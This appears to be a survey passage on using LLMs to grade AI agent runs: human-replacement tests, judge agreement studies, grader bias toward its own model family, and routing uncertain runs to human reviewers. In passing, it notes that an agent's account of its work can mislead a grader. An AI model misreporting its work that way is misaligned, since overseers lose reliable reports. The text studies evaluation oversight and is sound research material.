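The 10% limit is more lenient than it sounds because two of the three labels in the mixed panel come from people. If the LLM uses each label as often as people do, the panel's alpha drops from 0.60 to 0.56 when the alpha between the LLM and a single person is about 0.54. At that level, the LLM and a person disagree 15% more than two people do.

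AltRA-Test rejects the grader that passes everything. In the example with five failures, people agree perfectly, so the margin is zero, but the LLM's labels lower alpha from 1 to about 0.48.

### Eighteen LLMs on twenty datasets

Omar and colleagues first ran simulations in which they knew the true labels. With 200 items and four possible labels, LLMs that were more accurate than the simulated people passed 98% of the time, and less accurate ones passed about 1% of the time. When the tests were compared at any equal rate of wrongly accepting LLMs, AltRA-Test correctly accepted more LLMs than the Alternative Annotator Test or a one-directional version of the Statistical Turing Test.

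They then tested 18 LLMs on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. Some models can't handle every format, so there were 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the default prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, 71 combinations passed (35%). When each LLM used the best of up to five prompting techniques, 95 passed (47%). The second figure is somewhat inflated, because several attempts on the same items give an LLM more chances to pass by luck. The best single technique, a majority vote over three prompts, passed in 83 combinations.

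The results depended more on the task than on the LLM. Every LLM passed on one dataset, and none passed on four others:

| Dataset | What graders judge | Alpha, people only | Alpha with one LLM label | LLMs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | Star rating that fits a restaurant review | 0.72 | 0.77 to 0.79 | All 11 |
| Loneliness | How lonely the writer of a text is | 0.90 | 0.18 to 0.61 | None |
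| Flickr8k-Expert | Quality of an image caption | 0.87 | 0.64 to 0.85 | None |
| Measuring-Hate-Speech | Severity of hate speech | 0.53 | 0.27 to 0.50 | None |
| Persuasion | How persuasive a text is | 0.31 | 0.01 to 0.18 | None |

How much people agree with each other doesn't predict whether an LLM can replace one of them. People agreed more about loneliness than about restaurant reviews, yet no model could replace a person on loneliness, while even a model with 3 billion parameters could on the reviews. On the other datasets, the choice of model matters. With its best prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, while GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17, the same as the small open model Gemma 3 12B.

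In 49 of the 71 default passes, the LLM raised the panel's agreement. In 12, it lowered the agreement by an acceptable amount. Four other combinations failed even though the agreement had not fallen, because the estimate was too uncertain. A developer who looked only at whether alpha went up or down would have decided those 12 passes and four failures differently.

One dataset, CIFAR-10H, allowed a check against the truth because it contains human labels for small photographs whose correct labels are known. The people were right 94% of the time on average. Ten LLMs, with up to five prompts each, made 45 combinations of LLM and prompt. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test result reflects accuracy, but most of the 36 were easy to reject. Seven of the ten LLMs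 lowered the panel's alpha from 0.88 to 0.84 or less, far more than the margin of about 0.01. Naming the object in a photograph is also much simpler than judging a long trajectory.

Whether an LLM passes can depend on which test is used. AltRA-Test and the Alternative Annotator Test agreed on 68 of the 94 combinations where Omar and colleagues could apply both (a kappa of about 0.44). On a dataset about irony, nine LLMs passed AltRA-Test and none passed the Alternative Annotator Test. On a dataset about unsafe chatbot conversations, four passed AltRA-Test and nine passed the Alternative Annotator Test. There were no correct labels to show which test was right. A developer should therefore choose both the test and the margin in advance.

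### How many items people have to grade

About 100 items are often enough. For each LLM that had passed with 300 items, Omar and colleagues looked for the smallest number with which it would still have passed. They averaged this number over the datasets for each LLM, and the median of these averages was 111. In the simulations, a better LLM passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 94% with 150. With three labels each, 100 items require 300 human verdicts.

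Pass/fail grading needs more items, because having only two labels raises chance agreement and makes differences in accuracy harder to detect. With 200 items, a better LLM passed the test only 82% of the time. For a developer grading agent runs this way, 200 items is a more sensible minimum, and more would help if failures are rare. Too small a sample will mostly lead the developer to reject a good grader, since the rate of wrongly accepted LLMs stayed below 5% at every sample size in the simulations.

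### Errors that people and LLMs share

All these tests use human labels as the standard, so they can't detect a mistake that people and the LLM both make. If the people and the LLM grading the Lyon trip all rely on the agent's closing message, they will agree that the trip cost €310, and they will all be wrong. When a program can check the outcome, as it can with the charges in the booking system, its result is a better standard than a panel's labels.

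The people the LLM is compared with also have to be good at the task. Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could make an LLM look good by comparing it with weak graders, so they ask researchers to report who the graders were and how well they agreed. The same problem affects their version of the test for developers with only one expert. In that version, the LLM has to match the expert better than non-experts do, which is easy if the non-experts are careless.

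### When people hardly agree

AltRA-Test is too easy to pass when human agreement is very low. When human alpha is 0.05, the margin is 0.095, which is larger than alpha itself. Replacing one label in three with a random one lowers alpha by only about 0.03, so a grader that picks labels at random can pass. In simulations, random graders passed 62% to 92% of the time when human alpha was below 0.05, and 6% to 12% of the time when it was between 0.05 and 0.10. They never passed when it was above 0.10.

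Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Five of their 20 datasets fall below that. On one, about the quality of synthetic speech, human alpha was 0.05 and all seven LLMs passed with their best prompts. Those passes count towards the 95 but show little about the LLMs. A developer who finds agreement this low should rewrite the grading instructions before considering replacing people with an LLM.

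### Minority views

An LLM can also pass the test by matching only the majority's judgments. If most graders accept a five-minute change of trains, an LLM that accepts such changes will agree with most of the panel, even if the graders who travel with small children consistently object.

The dataset of unsafe conversations contains ratings from 123 people, whom Omar and colleagues divided into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four LLMs passed when tested against labels from all raters, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed within every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters, and one of them failed in two more groups. These failures are reasons to look more closely at those groups, but they don't prove bias, because all were narrow and testing an LLM on 13 groups makes it more likely to fail at least once by chance. Testing by group also requires more labels,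 since each group needs at least three labels per item.

### One task at a time

A pass applies only to the model, prompt and question the developer tested. An LLM that can replace a person in deciding whether a run failed may still be poor at finding the step that caused the failure. The developer would need new human labels to test that.

Passing a test on the right question would not be enough to show that an LLM can choose informative failures, because the tests show whether its choices are consistent with people's, and people may choose badly. An LLM could perfectly replace the person who picked repairs from the logs in Liao and Liang's experiment and still miss more than half of the gain available from running the agent.

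## Where LLM graders match people and where they fail

LLM graders agree most closely with people when the question is narrow, someone who knows the right answer has defined a pass, and the grader can see the evidence. They do worse on whole runs. Some models err mostly by failing good runs, which would add those runs to a collection of failure cases, while others err mostly by passing bad ones.

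### One subgoal at a time

The narrowest question for a grader is whether the agent did one particular thing. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani et al., 2026) used tasks from the airline part of τ²-bench and from ToolSandbox, a benchmark of phone-assistant tasks such as setting reminders. It rewrote the success conditions as grading notes, which are short statements of subgoals such as "Agent should enable Wifi". GPT-4.1 read the trajectory and judged several times, one note at a time, whether the agent had achieved the subgoal, and the majority verdict counted. People then labelled 274 of the subgoals. The table shows Cohen's kappa between the grader and the people, with the number of subgoals in brackets.

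| Agent | Airline tasks | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.93 (30) | 0.94 (35) |
| GPT-5 | 0.84 (42) | 0.92 (31) |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 (27) | 0.80 (32) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 (37) | 0.60 (40) |

Most of these values are high, but each comes from only nine or ten tasks. GPT-4.1 achieved roughly nine in ten ToolSandbox subgoals, so a sample of 40 would contain about four failures. If the grader missed two of them and made no other mistakes, kappa would fall to 0.64. People could also label a subgoal "ambiguous", and Chong and colleagues counted every such label as agreement with the grader, which raises kappa. They don't report how well people agreed with each other.

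The grader also reads only the trajectory, so if a tool reports a booking that never reached the database, the grader will pass the subgoal.

Chong and colleagues also had the LLM describe what went wrong. People first wrote their own descriptions of the errors, then judged whether the LLM's descriptions meant the same thing. They disagreed with the LLM on 6% to 23% of subgoals, depending on the agent and benchmark. These percentages appear to include subgoals with no error to describe, so the LLM probably misdescribed a larger share of the failures.

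### Checklists for professional work

*Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger sample, with 600 professional assignments. In one, the agent has to work out which bug fixes affect a company's chip and send a manager the answer along with a workbook. Experts in each field wrote a checklist for every assignment. Each item names an expected outcome and the evidence that would confirm it.

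The grader is an agent that opens the submitted files, inspects the simulated applications and compares what it finds with reference material that people have checked. It does not have to solve the assignment itself. To test it, people independently labelled 732 checklist items from 60 submissions and settled their disagreements. The grader agreed with the final labels on 709 items (96.9%) when it ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, 712 on Claude Opus 5 and 699 on GPT-5.6 Sol. The choice of model made little difference once the checklist and the evidence were in place. When the DeepSeek grader graded 556 items three times, it gave the same verdict each time on 553 of them.

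The 96.9% is raw agreement. If the agents satisfied most items, a grader that passed every item would also have high agreement with people. Zhao and colleagues don't report kappa or how often people agreed with each other before settling their differences.

High agreement on items also doesn't guarantee high agreement on whole assignments. An assignment has 27 items on average, and a submission passes only if it satisfies all of them. If a grader wrongly failed 3% of satisfied items and its errors were independent, it would pass a flawless submission with 27 items only 44% of the time. For the fifth and last assignment in each series, which averages 37 items, the figure would be 32%. The grader probably does better, because real errors tend to cluster and some wrongly pass unsatisfied items. But we can't tell from the validation sample how much better. The sample also averaged only 12 items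 per submission, so it may cover simpler assignments or only parts of the checklists.

### How well the agent worked

Some questions have no single right answer, such as whether the agent worked efficiently. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, had Claude Opus 4.8 score each turn of a run on four qualities: whether the agent was pursuing the right goal, how efficiently it worked, how well it used its information, and whether it checked its results. Each task has a rubric that describes what the agent would do at each of five levels. In a task about reconciling sales records, an agent gets top marks for efficiency if it reads all three files in one go, and low marks if it rewrites its code from scratch instead of fixing it.

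Three experts scored 50 turns from 25 tasks with the same rubrics, after practising on five others. The grader's kappa with their averaged scores was 0.851, close to the 0.874 among the experts. In 87% of disagreements, the grader and the experts differed by at most one level. Agreement was highest on pursuing the right goal (0.872) and lowest on checking results (0.829), probably because people differ more about how much checking is enough.

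The two overall kappas are not quite comparable, because the grader's measures agreement with averaged scores and the experts' measures agreement between individuals. The sample of fifty turns is also small. Still, the result is good for such a vague question, and the rubrics are a likely reason. Experts wrote the rubrics for 40 of the 320 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rest using those as examples, and people revised or rejected the inadequate ones. Wu and colleagues didn't compare the grader with one that had no rubric, so we don't know how much the rubrics contributed.

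### Whole runs with images and tools

A developer collecting failures needs one verdict on each run. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on agents that have to act on photos, documents and screenshots, for example by filling a shopping cart from pictures of products. A run passes only if the agent completed the task, got all the details right, used its tools validly, caused no side effects and reported accurate information. An agent's account of its work can mislead a grader, so Ma and colleagues told theirs to trust tool results and the database over the agent's claims.

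Three experts independently graded 100 trajectories, 20 from each of five agents, using the same instructions and evidence as the grader. All three agreed on 84, and the average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.78. By majority verdict, 44 trajectories were good and 56 were bad. The last column of the table shows how many of the trajectories each grader rated bad were actually good.

| Grader | Raw agreement | Kappa | False failures, of 44 good runs | Missed failures, of 56 bad runs | Good runs among those it failed |
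|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 87% | 0.74 | 3 | 10 | 3 of 49 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 0.71 | 12 | 2 | 12 of 66 (18%) |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 0.68 | 7 | 9 | 7 of 54 (13%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 0.58 | 18 | 2 | 18 of 72 (25%) |

With 100 runs, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.13 or more, so the ranking of the first three graders is unreliable. The graders differ much more clearly in the kinds of errors they make. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 have almost the same raw agreement, but Sonnet wrongly fails four times as many good runs as Qwen, while Qwen wrongly passes five times as many bad runs as Sonnet.

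Ma and colleagues chose Sonnet as the grader because it rarely passes a bad run, so the success rates in their benchmark aren't inflated. Someone collecting failure cases should prefer Qwen, because nearly a fifth of the runs that Sonnet marked as failures were good. Qwen missed 10 of the 56 failures, but a developer with plenty of failures can do without some of them.

The same Sonnet model did far worse on a second question about the same 100 runs. An LLM played the user, and Sonnet judged whether this simulated user had behaved properly, which included sounding natural and passing on every necessary detail. One person labelled the runs and found that the simulated user had misbehaved in ten. Sonnet caught four of these and wrongly failed 17 of the other 90. Raw agreement was still 77%, but kappa was only 0.14. Ten bad cases are too few for a precise estimate. The criterion was also looser,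 since the person had been told to overlook mild unnaturalness and Sonnet may have used a different threshold.

### Phone agents and their screenshots

The largest of these studies, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), collected 931 runs by four agents operating Android phones, across 59 apps. Two to four graduate students graded each run. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time, and the graders resolved disagreements through discussion. They passed 53% of the runs, so an LLM grader can't score well by always giving the same verdict.

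Wang and colleagues combined each of six grading methods with each of five models. These 30 graders matched the final labels on 76.4% to 90.9% of runs. The best graders agreed with the labels about as often as two people agreed with each other, though discussion had made the labels more reliable than one person's verdict.

The best grader used the simplest method, which Wang and colleagues designed as a baseline. The LLM receives the task, the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots spread across the run, then judges whether the agent succeeded. The instructions are to give credit for corrected mistakes, and they leave out very strict conditions, which tend to make a grader fail good runs. In 25 comparisons with published methods running on the same model, the baseline was significantly more accurate in 15 and significantly less accurate in none. With GPT-5-mini it used about 3,500 tokens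 per run, compared with 21,900 for the published method closest to it in accuracy.

The number and size of the screenshots made a large difference to the grader's accuracy. GPT-5-mini was right on 83.8% of runs when it saw only the last screenshot and on 90.8% when it saw up to 48. Accuracy fell to 86.7% when it saw up to 192 very small screenshots with the total number of pixels held constant, presumably because the text became hard to read. Adding a list of the buttons and fields on each screen had little effect on Qwen2.5-VL 72B.

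The following table converts the published results for three of the graders into the error rates that matter to someone collecting failures.

| Grader | Accuracy | Good runs it failed | Bad runs it passed | Good runs among those it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple method, Gemini 3 Flash | 90.9% | 4% | 15% | 5% |
| All screenshots with detailed guidelines, Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 80.1% | 2% | 40% | 3% |
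| Last screenshot and its screen elements, GPT-5-mini | 76.4% | 38% | 7% | 32% |

The second and third graders differ by less than four points in accuracy. But nearly a third of the runs the third grader marks as failures are good, compared with 3% for the second. The second grader, however, misses many real failures.

Combining graders involves the same trade-off between reliable passes and reliable failures. With GPT-5-mini, Wang and colleagues passed a run if at least three of the six methods voted for success. About 8% of the runs that failed this vote were good. Requiring five votes made passes more reliable, but raised the share of good runs among the failures to about 27%. A strict rule therefore suits someone collecting successes for training, but not someone collecting failures.

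A grader that does well on some phone tasks usually does well on others. Wang and colleagues repeatedly chose the best of the 30 graders on five of their six benchmarks and tested it on the sixth. On average, it was 2.2 points less accurate than the best grader on that sixth benchmark. This is more encouraging than the large changes in rank between chatbot benchmarks, but all six benchmarks use Android phones and similar evidence.

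### The runs that most methods get wrong

To find out whether the grading method caused the errors, Wang and colleagues looked for runs that at least four of the five published methods had misjudged. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 such runs were false failures. With Qwen2.5-VL 72B, 71 of the 78 were missed failures. The same methods therefore made mostly opposite errors, depending on the model.

GPT-5-mini's false failures had three main causes:

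- In 12 runs, it relied too heavily on the last screenshot. An agent may complete the task halfway through and then move to another screen, where the result is no longer visible.
- In 9 runs, it didn't recognise an unfamiliar screen as a sign of success.
- In 7 runs, the agent had changed something that the screenshots didn't show.

Qwen missed failures mostly because it didn't check the request closely enough. In 27 runs, it overlooked a condition, such as that the car park had to be the nearest one. In another 27, it accepted a partly completed task. Both models also passed runs because the screen looked right, without checking whether the answer on it was correct (17 runs for Qwen and 8 for GPT-5-mini). Two people who independently sorted 30 of the errors by cause agreed on 29.

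Only 22 runs appeared on both lists. Those runs may be ambiguous or lack the necessary evidence, but most of the other errors seem to come from the model. A developer who finds a persistent error should therefore try a different model before writing a more elaborate prompt.

The graders' confidence ratings did not help identify doubtful cases. When prompted under the simple method to rate their confidence as high, medium or low, every model chose "high" for at least 95% of its verdicts and never chose "low".

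### When splitting the question backfires

Dividing a judgement into small questions can make grading less accurate, despite the high agreement on subgoals and checklist items. In one of the published phone methods, an LLM reads the task and lists the states that the agent must reach. The grader then looks for each state in a few neighbouring screenshots at a time, and passes the run only if the agent reached them all. This method was right on 78.1% to 83.7% of runs, depending on the model. Asking a single question about the whole run was right on 84.9% to 90.9%. With GPT-5-mini, the method marked 36% of the successful runs as failures.

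The requirement that a run reach every state explains only some of the accuracy gap with the simple method. When Wang and colleagues counted runs that reached at least 80% of the states as passes, accuracy with GPT-5-mini rose from 78.1% to 81.2%, still far below the simple method's 90.8%.

Another likely cause is who wrote the criteria. The people who wrote the checklists in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark knew what a correct submission contained, and Chong and colleagues derived their notes from the benchmarks' own answers. In the phone method, an LLM had to guess the criteria from the request alone. For the Lyon trip, it might require the agent to compare at least three hotels, which the traveller never asked for, and then fail a good booking. It could also leave out the requirement that the total be below €400. Grading a few screenshots at a time may add to the errors, because a condition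 set early in a run can depend on something that happens much later.

The measurements also differ. Agreement on single items doesn't include the errors that accumulate when a program combines 27 verdicts into one, whereas Wang and colleagues measured the final verdict. The results are therefore compatible. Splitting the grading into parts helps when someone who knows the answer writes the parts and the grader can find the evidence for each. If nobody has written such criteria, it's better to start with one question about the whole run.

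A developer can also use the checklist to identify what went wrong, which helps with grouping failures and writing lessons, and use a separate question to decide whether the run failed. In either case, people should check the final verdict on whole runs, even if the checklist items have already passed a separate check.

### Do graders favour their own model family?

If the grader and the agent come from the same family of models, the grader might be too lenient. Comparing average grades can't settle this, because the family's agents may really be better. Their failures may also be harder to spot. Wang and colleagues corrected for both possibilities:

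1. Take only runs that people failed, and measure how often the grader wrongly passes those by its own family's agent.
2. Subtract how often it wrongly passes those by the other agents.
3. Calculate the same difference for the four models used as graders from other families, and subtract their average.

A positive result means the grader is unusually lenient towards its own model family. Across all six methods, the result for Qwen2.5-VL 72B was −8.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −11.6 to −5.8), so it was harsher on its own family. The result for GPT-5-mini was +2.1 points, well within the margin of error (−3.4 to 7.8). With the simple method alone, GPT-5-mini's result rose to +11.0 points, but this was borderline and based on 56 failed runs.

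Ma and colleagues found the opposite for a newer Qwen model. They had three graders judge the runs of ten agents and compared the success rates. Qwen 3.5 gave agents from its own family success rates 6.8 points higher than Gemini 3.0 Flash did, but gave other agents rates only 1.3 points higher, which suggests a bonus of 5.5 points for its own family. Compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the differences are 9.8 and 6.7 points, and the bonus shrinks to 3.1. People had not labelled all these runs, so we can't tell how much of the bonus comes from Qwen being too lenient and how much from the other graders being too harsh.

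The cause may be shared errors rather than favouritism. Many of the stronger agents' failures in this benchmark came from misreading an image, and a grader from the same family may misread the image in the same way and pass the run. Sonnet showed no comparable effect as a grader. It gave success rates 3.9 points lower than Gemini's for Claude agents and 4.2 points lower for the others.

Two further results are weak evidence that LLM graders favor their own model family. The lowest agreement in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* occurred when GPT-4.1 graded itself, but kappa doesn't show whether it was too lenient, and the samples contained few failures. In *ClawTrack*, Claude Opus 4.8 is the grader, and Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.7 have the two highest scores for work quality on tasks without images. Wu and colleagues had graders from three model families score the same trajectories and found an average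 correlation of 0.81, but correlations could remain high even if one grader gave its own family a few extra points.

The evidence doesn't show that LLM graders generally favour their own family, but a particular grader still might. The simplest precaution is to choose an equally accurate grader from another family, if there is one. Otherwise, a developer can apply the three-step test to their own runs if people have labelled enough failures by several agents.

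### What the errors do to an agent

Grading errors matter more when an agent learns from the verdicts. Wang and colleagues trained phone agents with 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. An agent earned a reward whenever its grader passed its attempt at a task. The researchers trained one agent with each of four graders, then used a program to measure each agent's success. The table shows the results for the best version of each agent.

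| Grader during training | Agreement with people | Bad runs among those it passed | Agent's success, easy tasks | Agent's success, all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 94.6% | 1% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 13% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 6% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 88.8% | 20% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

Agents did better when their graders were more accurate. The program had an advantage as a grader because it also ran the final test. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but the agent trained with GPT-5.2 did slightly better, perhaps because GPT-5.2 rewarded fewer bad runs. This difference disappeared on the full set of tasks when the researchers compared the agents' final versions instead of their best ones. Four graders are too few to establish how much each kind of grading error affects an agent's results.

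An imperfect grader can still improve the choice of training data. Wu and colleagues collected about 20,000 trajectories and fine-tuned three Qwen3 models on 5,000 successful ones. They either drew these at random or took the 5,000 that their grader had scored highest for the quality of the work. The selected trajectories produced better agents at every size:

| Model | Average task score, random successes | Average task score, selected successes |
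|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 30 billion parameters | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 80 billion parameters | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All the trajectories had reached the right outcome, so the grader's scores contained useful information beyond pass or fail. But because the experiment included only successes, it doesn't show that such scores can also identify informative failures.

Chong and colleagues came closer to testing that by adding the errors their LLM had found to the agent's instructions and running the agent again. On ToolSandbox, most measures of performance improved. On five airline tasks, chosen because the agents had made little progress on them, some measures improved and others got worse. The gains were more consistent when a person first rewrote the errors as advice, such as checking every requirement before changing a flight.

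## Dividing the grading between LLMs and people

An LLM that grades 90% of runs correctly still gives 100 wrong verdicts in every 1,000, and nothing in the verdicts shows which ones they are. People can correct some of them if the developer sends them the right runs. One workable procedure is:

1. A program settles every run that it can judge reliably.
2. One or more LLMs grade the rest.
3. People grade the runs on which the LLMs disagree, or on which one LLM changes its verdict when asked again.
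4. People also grade a random sample of the remaining runs, including runs that passed.
5. The developer uses random samples to correct the failure rate, and draws new ones when the agent, the grader or the kind of task changes.

### Sending people the disagreements

*ReCast*, which trains a model to find the step that caused a failure, needed labels for 1,496 failed runs by teams of agents. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each read the runs and named a step. Their usable answers were unanimous in 766 runs, and two out of three matched in another 346. People reviewed the remaining 384, about a quarter of the total.

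Luck can't explain so much agreement, because the failed runs averaged 26 steps and three random picks would match less than once in 600 runs. But the LLMs may all have made the same mistake, such as blaming a clumsy attempt to recover from an earlier error. *ReCast* describes no human check of the 1,112 labels on which the LLMs agreed, so it's unknown how many are wrong. Still, there is indirect evidence that the labels are useful. The model trained on them found the human-labelled step in 45% of short Who&When runs and 33% of long ones, more than any other method in the comparison.

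This rule doesn't work for pass/fail verdicts, because three graders choosing between two options always produce a majority, so no run would ever go to a person. Developers should instead send people every run on which the graders disagree.

How much this achieves depends on whether the LLMs make the same mistakes. Suppose two LLMs each grade 90% of runs correctly, and people settle the disagreements without error:

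| | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that people grade | 18% | 8% |
| Runs left with a wrong verdict | 1% | 6% |

When the LLMs share errors, they agree more often and leave less work for people, but six times as many wrong verdicts remain. The 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better response in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent graders would.

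A standard formula converts the average correlation between errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent graders:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

For these three LLMs, the formula gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent LLMs. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine LLMs from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, counting the majority answer from 100 people as correct. The nine LLMs were worth 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent graders with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. A third of the questions were among those that divided people most, so unanimous verdicts on clearer questions are probably more reliable.

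Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from a single company. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models (a correlation of 0.07), but the small models were right only 66% of the time. By these figures, if a leading model were paired with a small one and people settled their disagreements, people would have to grade about 35% of cases, and about 4% of all cases would still have a wrong verdict. With two leading models, people would grade about 6% of cases, and about 5% of all cases would still be wrong. It is more useful to have people grade a random sample of the cases on which the LLMs agree, which also reveals mistakes the LLMs share.

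### From cheap graders to costly ones

Many runs don't need an LLM at all. Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, put three graders in order of cost to assess LAMBDA, an agent that analyses data. Each of its 153 questions had a single number as the right answer:

1. A program searches the agent's output for the answer and passes the run if the number is within 2% of the right one.
2. If the program fails the run, GPT-4o mini reads the full output, works out which number the agent meant and allows a difference of 3%.
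3. A person checks the results.

The person judged 72 runs good and 81 bad. The table compares those labels with the automatic stages, including a simpler program that takes the last number in the output as the answer.

| Grading method | Good runs passed, of 72 | Bad runs passed, of 81 | Good runs among those failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, last number | 19 | 0 | 53 of 134 (40%) |
| Program, passage most like the question | 62 | 0 | 10 of 91 (11%) |
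| Same program, then the LLM | 70 | 0 | 2 of 83 (2%) |

The 97% recall that Zheng and Hsu report is the share of good runs graded correctly, 70 out of 72. The last column matters more to someone collecting failures. With the simple program, 40% of the collected failures would have been good runs. Even the better program marked one run as a failure although the agent had clearly printed the correct answer, 0.61. The program had picked the 2 from the instruction to round to two decimal places, while the LLM found the right number.

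This order works because the program sometimes failed good runs but never passed bad ones, so the LLM only had to read the runs the program failed. For the Lyon trip, the LLM should instead read the trips that pass the budget check. A total above €400 is enough to fail a trip, but a total below €400 doesn't show that the weekend was relaxed. In general, a program that grades first should settle only the verdicts it rarely gets wrong.

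Getting the agent to state its answer clearly helped more than adding the LLM. In 98 runs, the system asked the agent once or twice to reply with a single number. Without these requests, the program and LLM together would have recognised only 25 of the 72 good runs.

In the human stage, a quick check of excerpts was less accurate than the graders it was meant to check. The person first judged excerpts of up to 100 characters, then reviewed the full record of every run. The judgements from excerpts matched the final labels in 136 cases (89%), while the program and LLM together matched them in 151 (99%). A quick check may help a developer decide which runs to read in full, but it shouldn't overrule a grader. The 99% may be somewhat too high, because a single person did the labelling and could see the automatic grades while reading the excerpts.

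### Grading the same run several times

If an LLM gives different verdicts when it grades the same run repeatedly, its verdict is probably uncertain. *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (Korthals, Akrong and colleagues, 2026) uses this to decide which student answers a teacher should regrade. In its procedure, SURE, an LLM scores each answer 20 times. The most common score becomes the grade, and the share of scores that match it is the certainty. If 13 of the 20 scores match, the certainty is 0.65, which is below the threshold of 0.7, so the answer goes to a person.

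The researchers used the work of 46 students on five programming assignments. They set the threshold on the first assignment and tested it on the other four. They replaced each uncertain score with one that a randomly chosen human grader had already given.

| Grader | Correct scores after regrading | Human grading time saved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78% | 42–59% |
| GPT-5 nano | 87% | 40–80% |
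| gpt-oss-20b | 89% | 78–87% |
| All three combined | 93% | 26–58% |
| People alone | 91–95% | – |

Single LLMs saved people a lot of time partly because they were often certain of wrong grades, which people then never checked. Combining the three LLMs made certainty a better indicator of whether a grade was right, but left people with more answers to regrade. The combined LLMs alone gave one student a grade 3.2 points too low on a ten-point scale, whereas the largest error after regrading was 0.4 points. A reanalysis suggested that a strong reasoning model such as GPT-5 might not need human regrading on these assignments.

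Repeated grading can't reveal an error that the LLM makes every time. The checklist grader in *Continual Learning Exam* was wrong on about 3% of items but almost never changed its verdict, so repetition would miss most of its errors. The method also needs some randomness in the LLM's answers. Korthals and colleagues tried to create more variety by reordering the rubric or telling the LLM to be strict or lenient, but neither improved accuracy. Translating the prompt into other languages made accuracy worse.

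If many uncertain runs involve the same criterion, the criterion may be at fault. One of the course's rubrics originally deducted a point if the student didn't "explicitly" mention division by zero, and LLM grading was wrong on 45% of the answers. After the researchers changed the rubric to accept any explanation of the idea, the error rate was 14%. The two figures may come from different models, but trying a new wording still takes much less work than regrading hundreds of runs.

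### Checking runs that passed

People who review only the runs a grader marked as failures will find the good runs it marked by mistake, but not the failures it missed. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, people who review all 260 marked runs will remove the 80 good ones and have 180 real failures. They will then put the agent's failure rate at 18% instead of 20%, because the other 20 failures are among the runs they didn't review.

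The developer therefore needs a random sample of the passed runs. A clean sample is less reassuring than it looks. If the grader missed a share m of failures among the runs it passed, the chance of finding none in a sample of 100 is (1 − m)¹⁰⁰. This chance is still 5% when m is 3%, so a clean sample of 100 is compatible with a miss rate of about 3%. A handy approximation, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of runs checked:

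| Passed runs checked, no failure found | Miss rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Three per cent of the 740 passed runs is 22, so although the grader in the example missed 20 failures, a sample of 100 passed runs would contain none of them about one time in 20.

Reviewers should receive passed and failed runs in mixed order and without the grader's verdicts, which they might otherwise simply confirm. The sample should include runs on which several LLMs agreed and runs that got the same verdict every time they were graded, because people would otherwise never see them.

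### Correcting the failure rate

A developer who wants to know how often the agent fails doesn't need a correct verdict on every run. The grader in the example failed 26% of runs instead of 20%, but its known error rates (90% of failures caught, 10% of good runs wrongly failed) are enough to correct this. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction by adding up the two ways a run can receive a given verdict. For failures, this gives:

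flagged rate = catch rate × true rate + false-failure rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the form in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026):

true rate = (flagged rate − false-failure rate) / (catch rate − false-failure rate) = (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.20

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. The developer has to estimate the error rates from runs that people have graded, and the formula magnifies any mistake in those estimates. The magnification grows as the catch rate gets closer to the false-failure rate, because the denominator shrinks.

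Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes both sources of uncertainty. Suppose the LLM grades 10,000 runs, and people grade a random 200 of them and find 40 failures. The LLM catches 36 of the 40 and wrongly fails 16 of the 160 good runs. The developer can then estimate the failure rate in several ways:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
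|---|---|---|
| LLM's verdicts, uncorrected | 26% | ±0.9 points |
| People's 200 verdicts only | 20% | ±5.5 points |
| Correction with the error rates | 20% | ±5.3 points |
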